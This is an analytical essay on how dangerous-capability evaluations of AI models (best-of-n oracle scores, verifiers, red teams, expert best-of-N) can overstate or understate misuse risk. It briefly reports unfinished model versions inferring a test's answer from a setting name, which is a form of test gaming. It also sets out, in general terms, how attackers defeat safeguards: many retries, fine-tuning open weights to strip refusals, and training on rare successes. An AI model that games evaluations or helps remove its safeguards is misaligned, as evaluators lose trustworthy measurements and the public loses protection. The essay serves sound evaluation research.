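Some of Astra's successes may also come from memory, which OpenAI thinks may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. But recall doesn't explain the whole result. On a second set of flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

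Success on a test may not carry over to a real target. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that real tasks aren't drawn from a standard test set, so performance on them could be better or worse. OpenAI's staff ran into this when they had Astra attack a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts supervising it found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. Someone without those experts might have counted the first attack as a success until they tried it on a real target.

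### Whether anyone can make that many attempts

Most people can afford a few dozen attempts. Safeguards are a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose a model answers a harmful request correctly 5% of the time, but the safeguards let only one request in ten through. Each attempt then succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the coverage of ten attempts falls from 40% to 5%. This assumes that each request gets through or fails independently. If the attacker finds a way past the safeguards that works every time, coverage goes back to 40%.

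To account for persistent attackers, OpenAI tests its safeguards by giving automated attackers n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is an oracle best-of-n score from the attacker's side. The oracle is realistic here because anyone can tell a refusal from an answer, though that doesn't mean they can tell whether the answer is correct.

For biology, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer getting past its safeguards, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many steps. Refusals, blocks and account bans would interrupt that work. This argument is reasonable for a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers, but it doesn't apply to a model whose *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. In its example guidelines for evaluators, METR expects that a small amount of further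 training would remove a model's ethical refusals, which would leave the attacker's computing power as the only limit on attempts.

### Whether the attacker can tell what worked

Hackers can often tell immediately whether they have broken into a system, but the beginners in the Active Site trial often couldn't tell good laboratory advice from bad. Recruiting someone who can tell would help a serious group, but the people best at judging a model's attempts often need the model least. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to work at drawing out the abilities of a model that is no better than they are.

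That reply gets weaker as models improve. A skilled group gains a lot from a model that does things the group can't do, or that does familiar work at a much larger scale. In OpenAI's browser test, the experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they weren't allowed to give it ideas. A group with similar skills could have left the search to the model and used its time to check the results.

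The premise that users can recognise success can therefore be true of some users of a model but not others, and a single oracle score can't reflect that difference.

### The case for keeping the oracle score

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider what people will be able to do with it later, and selection is among the things likely to improve. In the second section's example, a more accurate verifier raised selected accuracy from 32% to 89% with no change to the model or its fifty attempts. An estimate based on today's verifiers would leave out this kind of gain, which the oracle score already includes.

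If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can repeat the test as verifiers improve and tighten the safeguards if necessary. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends periodic retesting. The usual method is to have a *red team*, a group of testers who play the attacker, get as much as they can out of the model. If the team is larger and more skilled than the attackers it represents, its best result is a reasonable upper limit on what they could get. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try.

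Caution matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights after publishing them, and Redwood Research doubts that any red team could stand in for everyone who might improve such a model over the following years. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives another reason to look at the best result as well as the average. A single dangerous answer could do a lot of harm, and a model's best answer today may be an early sign of what it will do routinely with better tools.

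The oracle score is a cautious figure, but it isn't an upper limit on what the model can do. It limits only what someone can get by choosing one of the n recorded attempts, made with the same prompts and tools. METR's guidelines aim higher. They ask evaluators to estimate what a model could do after plausible further work on it, without doing all that work themselves. Evaluators sort failures by how easy they would be to fix:

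- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Evaluators should fix these or count the run as a success.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on practice tasks, then count the ones that remain.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and does harm on others. Evaluators can treat them either way, within certain rules.

These categories would usefully divide the verifier gap. METR counts a failure as spurious if the agent submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left, and as real if the agent checks the answer but judges probabilities badly. An oracle score treats both failures as if somebody had fixed them. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses that it hadn't yet tried in a full evaluation, so the boundaries between the categories may well change.

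METR also treats a large spread between runs as a warning. In its example, an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task. The average is 3.3 and the best of six is 9. The agent may be capable of a 9, but the spread could also come from a lucky guess, a crash in the low-scoring runs or an ambiguous instruction, and someone has to read the runs to find out.

### Where the score overstates the risk

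The oracle score is most misleading for tasks where the user can test only a few attempts, because the score keeps rising as the model writes more of them.

OpenAI has tested one biological selection problem directly. The model received five designs for a protein meant to attach to a given target and had to identify the ones that worked. Laboratory experiments had shown that exactly one did, but the model wasn't told how many. The designs were similar, and existing software had rated them all highly. Choosing one at random would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 0%.

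A score that far below chance probably reflects the format as well as the model's judgement, since a model that isn't told how many designs work can name several or none. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model inferred from the name of a setting on the test computer that only one design was right. Still, the result is no evidence that a user without a laboratory could have the model pick out its own best design.

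Overstating the risk may lead a developer to withhold a useful model or refuse legitimate researchers. An oracle score can also stop being informative. Suppose one model solves a task 10% of the time and its successor solves it 60% of the time. With 50 attempts, both have coverage above 99%, so the oracle score barely changes. But a beginner who can try only one answer is six times as likely to succeed with the successor.

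Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on CyScenarioBench, its set of ten long hacking tasks. Astra solved nine of them at least once, 50% more than the six GPT-5.6 Sol solved. Astra's average success rate was 59%, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. The average matters more to an attacker who gets only one attempt at a real network.

### Where the score understates the risk

Evaluators usually make far fewer attempts than a determined attacker could. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 45%. Thirty failures without a success would lower that limit to about 10%, and about 300 would lower it to 1%. Even a 1% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can make a thousand attempts and can clearly tell when one succeeds.

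Better tools can matter more than extra attempts. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Another team then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt each, and all of them when allowed several. If every flaw had the same 5% chance, the model would have needed about 25 attempts per flaw with the old scaffolding to reach 71%. Because some flaws are harder than others, it would probably have needed many more.

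Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to find a capability is weak evidence that a model lacks it. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs at drawing out a model's abilities, but perhaps not a government with its own specialists. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

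Someone who has a model's weights can make its rare successes much more common by having it attempt practice tasks many times and training it on the attempts that pass a check. Suppose the model succeeds 1% of the time on each of 100 practice tasks. With 200 attempts at each, it produces about 200 successes to learn from. If training raises its success rate on new tasks of the same kind to 40%, a user who picks an answer without checking it will be right 40% of the time.

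This weakens the argument that a scarcity of checks protects against misuse. The attacker needs a check for the practice tasks, but not for the task they care about. The practice tasks must resemble the real one, and their check has to be very accurate. If 1% of the model's attempts are correct, a verifier that passes 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones would produce training material that is only 8% correct. To reach 99%, it could pass only about one in ten thousand wrong attempts. Programs that run hacking exercises can meet that standard, but few cheap checks in biology can.

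Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to measure the worst case by training gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes attempts and is trained to produce more like the ones that score well. They trained it to find hidden flags in hacking exercises and to do biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to the web. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. This result was reassuring about gpt-oss in 2025, but it is poor evidence about today's much stronger open models.

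### Whether training adds ability

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing successes more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems at least once when given many attempts. This suggests that training concentrated the models on solutions they could already find, and even caused them to lose a few.

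*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion after training a small model for much longer. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. Lucky guesses complicate the comparison because they raise the original model's coverage at large n without showing any ability that training could have removed. Both findings could be right, because the studies differed in training length and task mix.

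This disagreement matters less for estimates of risk, because under either view a low single-attempt score offers little reassurance once the weights are public. If training only makes rare successes common, the oracle score at a large n is a rough ceiling on the single-attempt accuracy that training could produce. A high oracle score would then be a warning even if nobody can pick out the successes yet. If training adds new abilities, an attacker who trains the model could exceed even the original oracle score.

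### Charging for the expert's help

An oracle score gives the model credit for its selector's knowledge. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried to remove that credit with a method called *expert best-of-N*, for tasks that a model couldn't complete unaided. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains the method and tests it.

At each step of a task, the model writes several possible next actions. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that looks like progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method charges

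log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking the first action counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6. To estimate how often the model would succeed without the expert, the evaluator starts from a probability of 1 and halves it once for every bit. This is the same as multiplying together 1/(i(i + 1)) for every step, where i is the position of the action the expert picked. If the expert picks the first action, then the third, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

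The penalty comes from treating 1/(i(i + 1)) as the chance that the model would have taken action i by itself. These chances add up to 1 over an infinite list of actions, and they shrink fairly slowly, so the method doesn't treat unusual actions as almost impossible. But they don't depend on how many of the actions would have worked. If every action at a step makes progress, the expert adds nothing, yet the method still applies a 1-bit penalty, which halves the estimate.

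Højmark and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the real success rates of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten small tasks. They ran each task 100 times without help, then three times with an expert choosing among 16 actions at each step. Six of the ten results are below.

| Task | Success without help | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the number 1, then keep doubling it | 96% | 0.4% |
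| Analyse a table of food sales | 95% | 5.5% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 0.2% |
| Write and use a script for a number sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| Work out who gave no gift in a gift exchange | 48% | 1.7% |
| Modify a small program twice | 3% | 0.8% |

All ten estimates were too low, even though leaving out failed expert-guided runs, as Højmark and colleagues did, should have raised them. The estimates also put tasks in the wrong order. The estimate for the doubling task, which the model nearly always solved, was half the estimate for the programming task, which it nearly always failed. The doubling task has eight steps, and counting 1 bit for each gives (1/2)^8, or 0.4%, the figure in the table.

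No formula for converting total bits into a success rate could fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. Each step adds a bit to the total but leaves the real success rate almost unchanged. With enough added steps, the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one, so any formula would give both tasks the same success rate. It would be better for the expert to count how many of the 16 actions make progress. If 12 do, the success rate for that step is about 75%. The expert then has to read every action, which takes more time.

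DeepMind also used a *milestone* method, which estimates the success rate for each stage of a task and multiplies the rates together. It needs fewer runs than testing the whole task, but it assumes the model has to pass every milestone in order. When Højmark and colleagues counted any correct final answer as a success, the real rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method's estimates were generally too low. On a puzzle hunt through a set of folders, the estimate was 39% and the real rate was 79%, because the model often found the answer without submitting each intermediate result correctly.

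Using the success formula, a selector's help can also be measured in bits. When a verifier accepts an attempt, the odds that the attempt is correct are multiplied by t/f, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor is the number of bits the verifier provides. With p = 0.05, the odds start at 1 to 19. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 provides log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, and raises the odds to 9 to 19. That is a 32% chance of being correct, the precision ceiling from the second section. A verifier that accepts everything has t = f and provides 0 bits, which is enough for easy steps. For a task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, a user needs about 10 bits to reach even odds.

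Whether to reduce a model's score to account for help depends on who is using the model. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task only when an expert guides it at every step. This is weak evidence that the model would be dangerous if a beginner with no such expert used it. But for a group that employs one, the guided success rate is the relevant figure, and subtracting the expert's contribution would hide the risk.

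### What developers report and what the standards ask for

Developers give their models very different numbers of attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers published about their methods. OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at hacking tasks, Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tests, and Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five attempts at long virology questions. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, Future of Life Institute found no mention of methods for bringing out a model's full ability.

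Developers sometimes run a model many times on each task and report its average success rate rather than a best-of-n score. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 thirty times on each of 35 hacking challenges from a set called Cybench and reported an average single-attempt success rate of 89%. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving every challenge in all ten attempts, so both measures would give 100%.

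OpenAI also dropped the older hacking tests on which it had reported best-of-12 scores, because its models were scoring close to the maximum. For GPT-6 Astra, it used five attempts on ExploitBench. On SRE-Bench, which involves working out how compiled programs function, it reported both pass@1 and pass@4. Astra's pass@4 was 99.2%, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting both pass@1 and pass@4 is a clear improvement because readers can see how much of the score depends on retrying, but they still can't see how much of it a user could achieve without the answer key.

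Under STREAM, developers should report how they sampled and chose the model's answers, any limits on computing, and how many times they ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues expect that the average and maximum scores will usually be the most informative. They also want readers to be able to judge whether the testing matched the skill of realistic attackers.

However, STREAM's criteria don't cover who could have picked the best answer without the answer key. One of its example passages describes generating five responses to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one, but doesn't mention how a user would find it. In its sample table of results, an invented model's score rises from 52.6% to 63.7% when the evaluator switches from an average of five runs to the best of five. The evaluator also raises the computing limit, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from selection.

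The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must draw out a model's abilities as skilfully as relevant attackers would. They must also test the model with tools matching those it will have in normal use. Evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

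These are minimum requirements, and developers must also always use the best available methods, so they can't excuse weak testing by saying that the likely attackers are beginners. But the rules on elicitation let developers choose how many attempts to make and how to select among them. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests models, also uses elicitation experiments to model attackers, alongside a checklist for getting the best from a model. A description of the likely user's verifier would fit into either approach.

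### One model, two users

A report could give the oracle score and then show what it means for particular users. Suppose each attempt by a model has an independent 5% chance of producing a correct plan for some laboratory task. A beginner asks the model for ten plans, has it judge them, and has time to try one. A well-funded group asks for 200, has specialists read them, and can try three. These figures are invented.

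| | Beginner | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy | 5% | 5% |
| Attempts | 10 | 200 |
| Coverage (oracle score) | 40% | over 99.9% |
| Verifier | The same model | Specialists |
| Correct plans accepted (t) | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong plans accepted (f) | 30% | 2% |
| Selected accuracy | 13% | 68% |
| Real checks | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that a correct plan works in their hands | 40% | 90% |
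| Overall chance of success | 5% | 68% to 94% |

The beginner's 5% is 13% multiplied by the 40% chance of carrying out a correct plan successfully. Each of the group's tries succeeds 61% of the time, so the chance that at least one of three independent tries succeeds is 94%. The lower figure, 68%, applies if the plans that pass are either all correct or all wrong, because extra tries then make up only for mistakes in the laboratory.

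The beginner's chances match the 5% single-attempt accuracy, so reporting only the oracle scores would overstate them eightfold. Reporting only the single-attempt accuracy would badly understate the group's chances, which are fairly close to the oracle scores.

The evaluator can measure t and f on marked attempts, but needs trials with people to estimate the chance of carrying out a correct plan. That estimate is much less certain, so a real report should give a range.

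Publishing the separate figures also lets readers update the estimate later. If a new AI judge cut the share of wrong plans that the beginner accepts from 30% to 2%, with everything else unchanged, selected accuracy would rise to 34% and the overall chance of success to 14%. Even a perfect judge would raise the chance of success only to 16%, because the ten attempts often contain no correct plan and the beginner often fails to carry out a good one. At that point, a better model or more practice in the laboratory would increase the risk more than a better judge would.
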